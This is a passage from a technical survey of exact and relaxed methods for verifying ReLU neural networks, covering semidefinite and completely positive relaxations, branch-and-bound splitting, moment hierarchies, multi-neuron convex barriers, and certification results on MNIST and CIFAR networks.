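The strengthened relaxation has only one equation per pair of layers, so it may leave slack in hundreds of other directions. For the max network on the unit square, the new equation changes nothing. At the semidefinite optimum, the vectors of the two inputs tilt away from the fixed vector e in opposite directions. The output's vector is the sum of the vectors of z and x₂, whose components perpendicular to e cancel. It therefore lies on the line through e, and s = t² already holds. The algorithm stops in the first round with a bound of 1.21, although f* = 1.

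The cancellation depends on the symmetry of this example. If the network instead computes the larger of x₁ − 0.2 and x₂, its true maximum is still 1. The layer relaxation gives about 1.133, and the strengthened relaxation gives about 1.128. The iterative method would therefore close only about 4% of the relaxation gap, even at convergence.

The strengthened relaxation would need enough equations to force some optimal solution to describe a real run for its limit to be exact. By Zhang's lemma, zero slack in every input coordinate would be enough. But the algorithm can handle its equations only because t is either known in advance or equal to the output, and the value of an input coordinate at the worst case is neither. A verifier that imposed s = t² on an input coordinate would have to search over the possible values of t, and with hundreds of coordinates, over all combinations of their values.

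### One equation for each neuron

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio find a set of directions that restores the original problem without requiring the matrices to have rank one. They start from the product constraint of a single ReLU, z(z − y) = 0 with y = wᵀx + b, whose quadratic part is z² − z(wᵀx).

Lan and colleagues prove that this quadratic form has at most one negative eigenvalue. It involves only two directions, z and the direction of w, so the eigenvalues can also be calculated directly. All are zero except

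λ = (1 ± √(1 + ‖w‖²))/2,

and only the one with the minus sign is negative. The quadratic part is therefore a positive multiple of one square minus a positive multiple of another. Let t be the weighted sum in the subtracted square. For the max network, the negative eigenvalue is −0.366 and t is proportional to 1.366(x₁ − x₂) + z.

Adding the equation s = t² for this one direction makes the neuron exact:

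1. The relaxation sets its own version of z(z − y) to zero, using the matrix entries in place of products.
2. Now replace the relaxed squares with the squares of the variables' actual values. The relaxed squares are never too small, so the square with the positive sign can only fall. The subtracted square does not change, because s = t².
3. The actual value of z(z − y) is therefore at most zero.
4. The relaxation also requires z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, which make z(z − y) at least zero. The product is therefore exactly zero, and z = ReLU(y).

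If the equation holds for every unstable neuron, the values in the relaxed solution form a real run of the network and the bound is exact, even if the matrices have slack in other directions. Neurons that are always on or always off don't need the equation, because the triangle constraints already make them exact.

These directions depend only on the weights, so the verifier can compute them once, whereas Ma and Sojoudi's directions change with every relaxed solution.

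### Splitting the interval of t

The equations are non-convex, so the method replaces each one with the secant inequality on an interval that contains t. The verifier needs little computation to get this interval from the known bounds on the activations.

Branch-and-bound then splits these intervals. In each round, it takes the part with the worst bound and picks the neuron with the largest |λ|(s − t²), the slack weighted by the size of the negative eigenvalue. It halves that neuron's interval and solves a semidefinite program for each half. It keeps every open part on its list, so it cannot certify a network while an unsafe part remains. Splitting also removes averages of different runs, which no cut can remove.

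A bound on each neuron's error follows from the argument for exactness. If t has an interval of width h, the secant error is at most h²/4, so the actual value of z(z − y) is at most |λ|h²/4. This product is never smaller than the square of the excess z − ReLU(y), so

z − ReLU(y) ≤ ½h√|λ|.

Halving the interval cuts the largest secant error to a quarter but only halves this limit on the excess. When y is far from zero, the excess is smaller, at most |λ|h²/(4|y|), so the fine splits are needed only where neurons are close to switching.

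### What the paper proves about convergence

Lan and colleagues write in their abstract that the method can "provably close the relaxation gap up to zero", but in their theorem about the algorithm they prove only that its bound is never worse than that of the layer relaxation and never passes f*. For convergence, they just state that the splitting can in principle continue until the bound reaches the true value.

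Most of the missing proof follows from the algorithm's own rules. If the algorithm runs forever, it produces an endless chain of parts, each inside the one before. The network has finitely many neurons, so the algorithm must split at least one neuron's interval infinitely often along this chain, and that interval's width h goes to zero. Whenever the algorithm chooses this neuron, the neuron has the largest weighted slack, which is at most |λ|h²/4. Every other neuron's weighted slack is therefore also at most |λ|h²/4, even if the algorithm has hardly split that neuron's interval.

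The relaxation of every neuron therefore becomes nearly exact at these steps, and so does the bound on the part. The part was chosen because its bound was the worst, so the overall bound converges to f*. Convergence does not require every interval to shrink, so this requirement is weaker than the general condition that the parts shrink to points. It does require solving the semidefinite programs exactly and allowing unlimited splits.

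The bound can converge to f* without ever equaling it. On the max network, the interval of 1.366(x₁ − x₂) + z runs from −1.366 to 2.366, and the neuron switches at 0. This point lies (√3 − 1)/2, or about 36.6%, of the way along the interval. The fraction is irrational, so repeated halving never cuts the interval at 0.

Some part always has the switch in its interior, and the bound on that part exceeds 1. To see why, suppose the vectors of x₁ and x₂ tilt in opposite directions by a small amount r. The box constraints allow both inputs to be about 1 − r², and the neuron can output r, so the network's output is about 1 + r − r². The slack in t is proportional to r², while the secant allows a fixed positive slack at the switch, so a small enough tilt satisfies every constraint and gives an output above 1.

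Two parts would be enough here if the verifier cut the interval at 0 instead of at the midpoint and recomputed the neuron's triangle on each part. The neuron would then be always on in one part and always off in the other, and both parts would return 1. The algorithm as printed cuts at the midpoint, because this gives the tightest pair of secants, and keeps the original triangles throughout.

The printed algorithm also cannot refute a property. It stops when the worst bound certifies the network or when no feasible part remains. If the network is unsafe, the part that contains the worst-case input remains, and the loop never ends. *An Enhanced SDR based Global Algorithm for Nonconvex Complex Quadratic Programs* (2019) presents a branch-and-bound method for signal processing that also keeps the best feasible solution found so far and stops when its value is within a tolerance of the relaxation's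 bound. A verifier can do the same by running the network on the input from each relaxed solution, and one of these inputs may be a counterexample.

### How the number of parts grows

If the verifier divides the interval of each of N unstable neurons into p pieces, it gets up to pᴺ parts. By the error formula, the excess in the max network is at most 0.52 before any split and at most 0.008 after six halvings, which produce 64 pieces. Guaranteeing an excess below 0.01 at every neuron of this kind therefore takes 64 pieces per neuron. With ten such neurons, that gives up to 64¹⁰ parts, about 10¹⁸, whereas splitting each neuron at its switch gives at most 1,024 parts and an exact bound.

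This count assumes a uniform grid. Branch-and-bound can avoid most of these parts by discarding safe ones early and splitting only where the slack is large. But the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, even for coarse splits. If 100 of the 6×100 network's 500 hidden neurons are unstable, halving each of their intervals once gives about 10³⁰ parts.

### How many images the two methods certified

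Both papers tested the first 100 images of each dataset, so one percentage point is one image. The label 6×100 means five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and other labels of this form follow the same pattern. MLP-Adv, MLP-LP and MLP-SDP are small networks that Raghunathan and colleagues had trained to be robust. The CF network was trained on CIFAR-10 and all the others on MNIST.

The attack column gives the share of images for which a gradient-based search found no adversarial example. No sound verifier can certify a larger share. β-CROWN is a branch-and-bound verifier that uses linear bounds and runs on a graphics processor.

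| Network | Radius | Attack | Layer relaxation | Iterative | Branch-and-bound | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 94% | 91% | 92% | 92% | 88% |
| MLP-LP | 0.1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| MLP-SDP | 0.1 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 91% | 75% | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| 9×100 | 0.026 | 86% | 35% | 47% | 47% | 69% |
| 6×200 | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 93% | 84% |
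| 8×1024 | 0.1 | 89% | 83% | 86% | – | – |
| 8×1024 | 0.3 | 34% | 28% | 33% | – | – |
| CF-3×20 | 2/255 | 20% | 17% | 18% | 18% | 17% |

Branch-and-bound, whose limit is exact, never certified more images than the iterative method, whose limit is inexact, and it certified fewer on two networks. These limits assume unlimited computation, but the runs stopped early. On the 6×100 network, a few rounds of the iterative method helped more than the few splits that branch-and-bound had time to make.

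On MLP-LP and MLP-SDP, the layer relaxation already certified every image that withstood the attack, so neither method could improve on it. The most room for improvement is on 9×100, the deepest narrow network, where neither method certified 39 of the 86 images that withstood the attack. β-CROWN certified 22 more images than they did on that network.

On a 3×50 network, the iterative method certified more images than the layer relaxation at every tested radius from 0.01 to 0.09. At several radii it reached the upper bound given by the attack. It took about twice as long as the layer relaxation.

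The comparison with the triangle relaxation is less reliable. Batten and colleagues report that the triangle relaxation certified 65% of images on MLP-Adv and 21% on 6×100. Both 2023 papers report 7% and 0% for the same networks and radii, although their figures for the layer relaxation match the earlier ones. The later papers may have used wider neuron intervals in their linear programs.

### Run times, rounds and splits

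The next table gives the average solver time per image in seconds. Each method's time appears next to the layer relaxation's time from the same paper, because the two papers report different times for that baseline on three networks.

| Network | Layer relaxation | Iterative | Rounds per image | Layer relaxation | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 1,866 | 2,471 | 0.1 | 2,036 | 2,161 |
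| MLP-LP | 145 | 203 | 0.3 | 260 | 284 |
| MLP-SDP | 6,643 | 10,612 | 0.2 | 6,643 | 6,800 |
| 6×100 | 1,414 | 3,749 | 0.5 | 1,034 | 1,379 |
| 9×100 | 446 | 625 | 2.8 | 446 | 625 |
| 6×200 | 3,180 | 5,597 | 0.5 | 3,180 | 3,875 |
| 8×1024, radius 0.1 | 1,883 | 2,509 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 8×1024, radius 0.3 | 404 | 817 | 0.2 | – | – |
| CF-3×20 | 3,663 | 4,264 | 0.7 | 3,663 | 5,315 |

The average number of rounds is low partly because the iterative method runs only on images where the layer relaxation fails. On MLP-SDP, there were at most 16 such images, and the average of 0.2 rounds over all images amounts to about 20 rounds in total. On 9×100, a similar calculation gives about four rounds for each of the 65 remaining images.

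Lan and colleagues state no cap on the number of rounds. They set the stopping tolerance to zero, so the loop should have continued for an uncertified image until J was exactly zero. The results don't show whether those runs reached that point or stopped for another reason. More rounds might have certified more images, or the strengthened relaxation might have been too loose.

The branch-and-bound paper reports neither the number of splits nor the limit on them, and says only that a verifier may set a maximum in practice. There were probably few splits, because branch-and-bound took only 2% to 45% longer than the layer relaxation alone. Solving both halves of a split even once for every rival class would take about twice as long as solving the original programs. The runs therefore used far fewer parts than the convergence argument may require.

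The two methods have identical entries for the 9×100 network, 47% and 625 seconds. But the iterative paper's own breakdown gives a total of 914 seconds, with 446 for the starting relaxation and 468 for 2.8 rounds at 167 seconds each. One of the papers may contain a copying error, so this row is weak evidence about how the methods compare.

An earlier paper from the same group, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio's *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (2022), suggests that cuts may help more on this network. The researchers multiplied activation bounds from adjacent layers and added the products to the layer relaxation as cuts, starting with those that involve the largest weights. They report that this raised the certified share from 35% to 70% on a network of about 1,000 neurons. The 35% matches the layer relaxation's result on 9×100, where the iterative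 method reached 47%. According to the iterative paper, its equations can be combined with these cuts, which would give a bound at least as tight as the cuts alone, but it reports no experiments with the combination.

Run time is still the main obstacle for all these methods. Certifying one image with them took minutes to hours, while β-CROWN took 0.1 to 461 seconds. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that semidefinite verifiers are limited to small models because of their cubic complexity. To avoid this, they derive a linear bound from the semidefinite relaxation and use it inside a fast bound-propagation verifier.

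## Moment hierarchies and completely positive programs

Most of the methods so far approach f* by splitting the problem into parts, and the number of parts can grow exponentially. Two other methods work without splitting. The moment hierarchy enlarges the matrix of the semidefinite relaxation level by level, and its bounds converge to f*. A completely positive program keeps the matrix small but puts a stricter condition on it, which makes the bound exact without further tightening. Neither method avoids the NP-hardness of verification. The hierarchy's matrices quickly become very large, and testing the stricter condition is itself NP-hard.

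### What each level adds

The semidefinite relaxation has an unknown for each product of two variables. The moment hierarchy, which Jean-Bernard Lasserre introduced in 2001, also has unknowns for longer products. At level d there is one for every monomial of degree up to 2d in the inputs and activations. These unknowns fill a moment matrix, whose rows and columns stand for the monomials of degree up to d. For the max network, with variables x₁, x₂ and z, the level-2 matrix has ten rows:

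1, x₁, x₂, z, x₁², x₁x₂, x₁z, x₂², x₂z, z².

The entry in row x₁z and column x₁z must equal the entry in row x₁² and column z², because both stand for x₁²z². The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, as it is for every actual run of the network and every average of runs.

The network's constraints also become stronger at higher levels. Level 1, which is the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, requires only that the relaxed value of g be nonnegative for each constraint g ≥ 0. Level 2 requires that the relaxed value of g·q² be nonnegative for every polynomial q of degree at most 1. Each level includes the constraints of the previous one, so the bounds never rise.

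The dual problem searches for an algebraic proof. Let F be the output to be maximised, gᵢ ≥ 0 the inequalities and hⱼ = 0 the equations. A number λ is an upper bound at level d if

λ − F = σ₀ + Σ σᵢgᵢ + Σ pⱼhⱼ,

where σ₀ and the σᵢ are sums of squares, the pⱼ are any polynomials and no term has degree above 2d. On a real run the right side is never negative, so F ≤ λ.

### Convergence, and levels that are exact

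*Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) gives the requirement for convergence, which is that the constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition. A verifier can ensure this by adding the inequality R − ‖v‖² ≥ 0, where v contains all inputs and activations. If the input set is bounded, the activations are bounded too, so with a large enough R the inequality excludes no actual run of the network.

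Putinar's theorem then guarantees a proof of the above form for every polynomial that is strictly positive on the real runs. For any ε > 0, f* + ε − F is such a polynomial, so it has a proof of some finite degree, and the bound at the matching level is at most f* + ε. A property that holds with a positive margin therefore has a proof at some finite level, but the theorem gives no practical estimate of that level.

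A verifier can sometimes tell from the solution that a relaxation is exact. According to *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the level-d relaxation is exact if its moment matrix has the same rank as the smaller block for monomials of degree up to d − 1, a condition called flat truncation. The solution is then an average of finitely many real runs of the network, and the verifier can extract their inputs. At level 1 the smaller block is a single entry, so flat truncation requires rank one. Higher levels allow higher ranks. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) reaches its maximum on [−1, 1] at both ends, and at level 2 the average of these two runs satisfies flat truncation with rank two.

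Chen and colleagues also cite a theorem by Nie that convergence is generically finite, meaning finite for all but exceptional choices of the polynomials' coefficients. But networks can be exceptions, because every ReLU contributes an equation of the fixed form z(z − y) = 0. The max network is one such exception. A level could give the true maximum of 1 only with a proof that 1 − x₂ − z is nonnegative.

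Consider the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the neuron is exactly at its switch and z = 0. The expression is 0 there, so every nonnegative term in the proof must be 0 as well. Now treat z as a free variable and raise it slightly. The expression falls at rate 1, but no term on the other side falls at first order:

- A sum of squares that equals zero has zero slope.
- The product z(z − x₁ + x₂) also has zero slope at this point.
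- The box constraints do not involve z.
- The two remaining constraints, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x₁ − x₂, both loosen as z grows.

So no such proof exists at any level. For this network, the polynomials that have a proof at a given level form a closed set, so if the bound at that level were exactly 1, it would have a proof. The bounds therefore approach 1 but never reach it, whereas the linear relaxation does reach 1 when split at the point where the neuron switches.

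### How the matrices grow

With n variables, the moment matrix at level d has (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows.

| Network | Variables | Rows at level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max network | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 inputs, 10 hidden neurons | 12 | 13 | 91 | 455 |
| 784 inputs, 500 hidden neurons | 1,284 | 1,285 | 826,255 | 354 million |

A semidefinite solver can handle the middle network at level 2, where the relaxation has 1,820 unknowns, but level 3 has 18,564. Splitting takes much less computation here, because solving at most 56 linear programs gives f* exactly. For the largest network, storing half of the symmetric level-2 matrix would take about 2.7 terabytes.

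Sparse versions of the hierarchy use a separate moment matrix for each group of variables that occur together in a constraint. They still converge if the groups overlap in a suitable way and each group has its own inequality of the form R − ‖v‖² ≥ 0. In a fully connected network, however, each first-layer neuron depends on every input, so a group must contain all the inputs and at least one neuron. For 784 inputs and one neuron, the moment matrix has 309,291 rows at level 2. Chen and colleagues conclude that even the sparse second level is impractical for real networks.

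### The levels that researchers could afford

Chen and colleagues instead combined a full level-1 matrix with level-2 matrices for small groups of variables. They used this to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change with its input. If L bounds this constant for the difference between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score, then changing the input by at most ε can raise that difference by at most εL.

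On an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, the partial second level lowered the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from 17.85 to 14.56. The largest value found by random sampling was 9.69, so the true constant lies between 9.69 and 14.56. The computation took a little over four times as long as level 1. With bounds of this kind, the researchers certified 67.63% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1, compared with 65% for an earlier gradient-based method. Even the exact Lipschitz constant usually overestimates the worst case, because the steepest slope need not continue across the whole input box, so these results do not show how close the hierarchy comes to f*.

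Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization*, turned this idea into a family of relaxations between one level and the next. The user chooses the number and size of the extra groups of variables. Between levels 1 and 2, for example, each group of eight variables adds a matrix with only 45 rows. They report that these relaxations improve on level 1 in robustness certification, where the full second level is intractable. They know of no method that guarantees the best groups, and when they compared eight selection rules on two graph-partitioning problems, random selection performed best most often. With small groups and a fixed level, the bound is not guaranteed to be exact.

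Another way to limit computation is to cap the size of each matrix. In *Tractable hierarchies of convex relaxations for polynomial optimization on the nonnegative orthant*, Mai, Magron and colleagues (2022) multiply the polynomial by a power k of 1 + ‖x‖² and search for a simpler kind of proof. Raising k adds matrices, but the user can keep each one as small as desired, and the bounds still converge. They report that, for certifying multi-layer networks, this gives better bounds than the standard hierarchy and runs several hundred times faster.

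They also prove that reaching accuracy ε takes a power on the order of ε⁻ᶜ, where c depends on the problem. This result requires the feasible set to have an interior. When the activations of a ReLU network are variables, the set of its actual runs has no interior, because the input fixes every activation, so the rate doesn't apply directly to that formulation. Kim, Gehret and colleagues (2026) still say in *Axiomatic Positivstellensätze for Function Algebras over Ordered Fields* that polynomial certificates for networks take considerable computation, even with methods that exploit sparsity.

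### An exact convex program

In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Robin Brown and colleagues first write the problem so that every variable is nonnegative. They split each pre-activation into a positive part z and a negative part z⁻ = z − y. The ReLU constraint then becomes

y = z − z⁻,  z ≥ 0,  z⁻ ≥ 0,  z·z⁻ = 0.

Slack variables turn the input inequalities into equations. For example, x ≤ 1 becomes x + s = 1 with s ≥ 0.

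Let v contain all these variables, and let the matrix V stand for their products. The program imposes each linear equation aᵀv = b together with its square, aᵀVa = b², and sets the entry of V for each product z·z⁻ to zero. It also requires the bordered matrix P, with first row (1, vᵀ) and remaining rows (v, V), to be completely positive, which means that P is a sum of terms uuᵀ in which every vector u has only nonnegative entries. A positive semidefinite matrix is also a sum of terms uuᵀ, but the vectors u may have negative entries. The completely positive matrices form a convex cone, since adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another.

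Brown and colleagues proved that the optimum of this program is f* for feed-forward ReLU networks of any depth, provided that the input set is a bounded polytope. They apply a general theorem by Burer, but the argument can also be made directly. Write each vector u as (ξ, w), where ξ is its first entry:

1. The top left entry of P is 1, so the squares ξ² add up to 1 and can serve as weights.
2. For each linear equation, the weighted average of aᵀw/ξ is b, and the average of its square is at most b². There is therefore no variation, and aᵀw = bξ holds for every vector separately.
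3. The products z·z⁻ are nonnegative in every vector and add up to zero, so each of them is zero.
4. If ξ is positive, w/ξ satisfies all the original constraints and is a real run of the network. If ξ is zero, w would be a direction in which the variables could grow without limit. A bounded input set rules this out, so w = 0.
5. The relaxed solution v is therefore a weighted average of real runs, and its output cannot exceed f*.

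Every actual run of the network also gives a feasible matrix, so the optimum is exactly f*. The optimal matrix doesn't need to have rank one. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose inputs form a square and which reaches its worst value at all four corners. The solver returned a matrix built from four nonnegative vectors corresponding to the four corners, and its value was within about 0.0002 of the true one.

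### Why the convex program is still hard

An algorithm can solve a convex problem efficiently if it can quickly check whether a point is feasible and, if not, find a cut that removes it. For a positive semidefinite constraint, computing the matrix's eigenvalues shows whether the point is feasible. If an eigenvalue is negative, the point is infeasible and a corresponding eigenvector gives the cut.

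No comparable test exists for complete positivity unless P = NP, because deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The valid cuts correspond to copositive matrices, the matrices M for which uᵀMu ≥ 0 for every nonnegative vector u. Checking this condition means minimising a quadratic function that may have many local minima, and the problem is co-NP-complete. The difficulty is unavoidable because the exactness theorem turns every verification problem into a completely positive program of similar size, so a fast method for such programs would also verify networks quickly.

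### What the doubly non-negative relaxation keeps and loses

The doubly non-negative relaxation replaces complete positivity with two conditions that are easy to check. P must be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix satisfies both conditions. The converse also holds for matrices with up to four rows, but it can fail for matrices with five.

For example, consider five variables in a ring and a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, 0.6 for each pair of neighbours and 0 everywhere else. Its entries are nonnegative and its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.03, so it is doubly nonnegative. If it were a sum of terms uuᵀ with nonnegative vectors u, the zeros would limit each vector to at most two nonzero entries, at neighbouring positions. Because p² + q² ≥ 2pq for any two numbers p and q, the diagonal entries would have to add up to at least twice the sum over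 the five neighbouring pairs, or 2 × 5 × 0.6 = 6. They add up to only 5, so the matrix is not completely positive.

Step 2 of the exactness argument still holds for the relaxation because it works for any positive semidefinite matrix, so each vector u still obeys the affine equations that connect the layers. The relaxation also implies every product of two input inequalities, because each inequality has its own slack variable and the product of two slacks is an entry of V. But step 3 fails because u may have negative entries. The products z·z⁻ can then be positive for some vectors and negative for others, so they can add up to zero even when none of the vectors describes a real run.

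For the max network, for example, the doubly non-negative bound is (10 − √2)/8, or about 1.073, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 0.875 and z = 0.198. This is tighter than the semidefinite bound of 1.21 and the 1.125 from a single product cut, but still above the true maximum of 1.

A verifier can tighten the relaxation further with a sequence of cones that Parrilo constructed in 2000. The cones shrink from the doubly non-negative matrices to the completely positive ones, and each gives a semidefinite program. When the inputs form a box, all the relaxed sets are bounded, so the bounds converge to f*. Brown and colleagues note that the higher levels scale poorly, and they tested only the first level.

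Their experiments used 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. The doubly non-negative relaxation was often exact. The relaxations by Batten and colleagues and by Fazlyab and colleagues were sometimes exact, and the original semidefinite relaxation never was. All three had median gaps orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly non-negative relaxation. The squared equations between layers were essential to the doubly non-negative bound, which had a relative error between 63 and 40,000 without them.

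### Rank-two solutions and their certificates

An interior-point solver needs a lot of memory for the doubly non-negative relaxation, which roughly doubles the number of variables and constrains every matrix entry. *(DNN)^2*, a paper from August 2026, uses Burer-Monteiro factorisation to avoid the full matrix, writing it as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The number of unknowns then grows linearly with the number of variables rather than quadratically. However, the factorised problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.

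When Y has two columns, each variable corresponds to a vector in the plane. The entries of YYᵀ are nonnegative, so no two of these vectors are more than 90 degrees apart, and they all fit within a quarter of the plane. Rotating them into the nonnegative quadrant makes every entry of Y nonnegative without changing YYᵀ. Every feasible matrix of rank two is therefore completely positive, and by the exactness argument its value is at most f*.

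By itself, the factorised solution gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so it cannot prove that a network is safe. Using it in a proof requires a certificate that no other doubly non-negative matrix, of any rank, has a higher value. With that certificate, its value is also an upper bound and therefore equals f*. If the doubly non-negative relaxation has a gap, no rank-two solution can have such a certificate. On the max network, for example, the factorised value is at most 1, while the relaxation's optimum is 1.073.

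The certificate comes from the multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the optimum. They combine into a matrix S, and if S has no negative eigenvalue, the solution is globally optimal. In earlier uses of the technique the multipliers were unique, so computing S once was enough. Here many matrix entries are zero, and many sets of multipliers are valid. The solver may return a set that fails the test even though another would pass.

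The researchers therefore search the valid multipliers for the S whose smallest eigenvalue is as large as possible. If that eigenvalue is nonnegative, the solution is certified. If it is negative, the solution is not optimal, provided the relaxation meets a mild regularity condition. The search is convex, but in the experiments it was a semidefinite program as large as the one the factorisation was meant to avoid. A future method could stop at the first multipliers that pass the test, but the researchers leave a scalable search to later work.

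The accuracy tests used random networks with two inputs, 100 of each shape. One series varied the width of a single hidden layer, and the other varied the number of four-neuron hidden layers. The doubly non-negative relaxation matched the true value to within 0.0001 in all but two instances, while the gap of the standard semidefinite relaxation grew with width and depth.

The factorised method found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the shape, and in 95% of cases on the networks with ten hidden neurons. No suboptimal solution passed the certificate check. In 0.075% of queries, the value was correct but the search for multipliers timed out.

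A separate test measured speed on networks with k inputs, k hidden layers of k neurons and k outputs. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11 (121 hidden neurons), while the factorised method's running time grew much more slowly. But all weights were 1 and the input set was a single point, so there was no worst case to search for. The comparison also omits the certificate, which involves a semidefinite program as large as the one that ran out of memory. The researchers say it is an open question whether the relaxation is exact as often on larger, trained networks.

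## Multi-neuron relaxations and the need to split

The completely positive program is exact because a single matrix covers the whole network. Linear relaxations take much less computation, but each of their constraints involves only a few neurons in neighbouring layers. Constraints on more neurons give tighter bounds, but in the November 2026 version of their paper, Mao and colleagues prove that for some networks the bound is never exact, however many neurons each constraint involves, unless the constraints span all layers at once or the verifier splits the input set.

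### The single-neuron barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied fast verifiers that relax each activation function separately. For ReLU networks, none of these can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation with the best intervals it can compute. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the linear programs and measure how tight that limit is. On one MNIST network, an exact solver with a time limit placed the share of test images that have an adversarial example between 16% and 34%, while the upper bound from the linear programs was 62%. For most of the MNIST networks, the smallest radius at which attacks succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the linear programs could certify.

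This limit became known as the single-neuron convex barrier. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a better choice of network cannot always avoid it, because no finite ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box. The proof shrinks the box around a point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ until every neuron either is stable or switches exactly on the diagonal. There, the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can replace the original without loosening the triangle bounds. The triangle upper bound for this simpler network on the unit square is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

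The barrier depends on what counts as a single neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes one ReLU together with the affine map that feeds it, using the known bounds on each of the map's inputs. This relaxation still treats one neuron at a time, but it is tighter than the triangle relaxation and gives the exact maximum for the max network.

### The best relaxation of a layer

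Mao and colleagues work with idealised relaxations that are at least as tight as any a verifier could compute under the same restrictions. They count each affine map and each ReLU step as a layer. The best layerwise relaxation, P₁, processes the layers in order. At a ReLU step, let S be the set of pre-activation vectors y that the constraints so far allow. P₁ imposes every linear inequality that holds for all pairs (y, ReLU(y)) with y in S, so the relaxed set is the convex hull of these pairs. The triangle relaxation is looser because it replaces S with a box and handles each coordinate separately.

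Pᵣ imposes all valid linear inequalities on the variables in each window of r consecutive layers. If the network has L layers, P_L describes the convex hull of its complete runs, so it is exact.

A weaker version of P₁, called Mₖ, jointly constrains all the inputs of a ReLU step and the outputs of at most k neurons at a time. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. On [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation can set the first neuron to 0.5 and the second to 0 at x = 0, which gives a bound of 0.5. M₁ also allows these values because it constrains the two outputs separately, but M₂ constrains them together and returns 0.

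P₁ is exact for every network with one hidden layer, since the output is then a linear function of the hidden activations. This exactness makes P₁ NP-hard to compute. For any graph, a one-hidden-layer network can take an input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each vertex i and add up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, using two ReLUs per edge. The sum is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the box, where it counts the edges between vertices set to 0 and vertices set to 1. Its maximum is the size of the graph's largest cut, which is NP-hard to find. The results below therefore concern a relaxation that is already impractical to compute for wide layers.

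### A hidden vector that no input produces

With two hidden layers, P₁ can fail. Mao and colleagues give a two-dimensional example whose true minimum is 1, while the relaxation returns at most 0 because it allows the unreachable point (1, 1). The following small network has the same values. Let x range over [−2, 2], let the first hidden layer compute p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), and let the output be

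|p − 1| + |q − 1|,

where the second hidden layer uses two ReLUs for each absolute value.

For every input, at least one of p and q is zero, so the reachable vectors (p, q) form an L from (2, 0) to the origin and up to (0, 2). One of the two absolute values is always 1, so the true minimum is 1. The convex hull of the L is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It contains (1, 1), where the output would be 0. If we negate the output and maximise instead, f* = −1 and f̂ = 0.

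The constraints on the second hidden layer cannot remove (1, 1), because they have to hold for every vector that P₁ allows at the first hidden layer. Each of those vectors therefore still has at least one allowed continuation. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any network cut into a front part f₁ and a back part f₂, the bound from P₁ is at least the maximum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁(𝒳).

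Averaging complete runs does not cause this problem. The inputs 2 and −2 both give the output 2, so the average of their runs has hidden vector (1, 1) and output 2, which is above the true minimum. P₁ keeps the averaged hidden vector but drops its link to that output. The second layer then maps (1, 1) to 0, as if it were a real hidden vector.

The triangle relaxation gives the same bound on this network, because the upper sides of both triangles reach 1 at x = 0. So even the best layerwise relaxation doesn't improve the bound.

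Multiplying the output weights by T makes the gap T, so the error can be arbitrarily large, but the true outputs grow by the same factor and the relative error stays the same. Mao and colleagues also construct networks for which the relaxed range of outputs is arbitrarily many times wider than the true range. The same L gives a simple example. The network p − ReLU(p − q) computes the smaller of p and q, which is 0 for every input. At (p, q) = (1, 1) the formula gives 1, so P₁ returns a bound of 1 instead of 0.

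The theorem holds for every input polytope with more than one point, because the first affine map can project any such polytope onto a chosen interval. Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs.

### Identity layers

The example network has five layers: three affine maps and two ReLU steps. Windows that cover enough of them restore exactness. Mao and colleagues prove that covering a fixed fraction α < 1 of the layers is not enough in general, so a verifier whose window grows with the network to cover, say, 90% of the layers is not guaranteed to be exact.

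They insert identity layers, which pass p and q on unchanged, between the front and back parts of the network. If there are at least r of these, no window of r layers includes both a layer that helps to produce (p, q) and a layer that uses it. The point (1, 1) then gets through as before. Each added layer lengthens the window too, but only by α on average, so the identity layers eventually outnumber the layers in a window. For front and back parts with L₁ and L₂ layers, a total depth of about

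(L₁ + L₂ + 1)/(1 − α)

is enough. With α = 0.9, the five-layer example grows to 60 layers, of which 55 are identity layers, while each window covers 54. With α = 0.99, it takes 600 layers.

Mao and colleagues therefore call the limit a universal convex barrier rather than a single-neuron one. They extend it to sigmoid, tanh and several other smooth activations.

The construction rules out a guarantee that holds for every network, but it doesn't show that large windows fail on trained ones. A verifier could delete the identity layers first. On the original five layers, windows of four layers are exact, because they cover the whole computation up to the last hidden layer, and the output is linear in that layer's activations.

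### Rewriting the network

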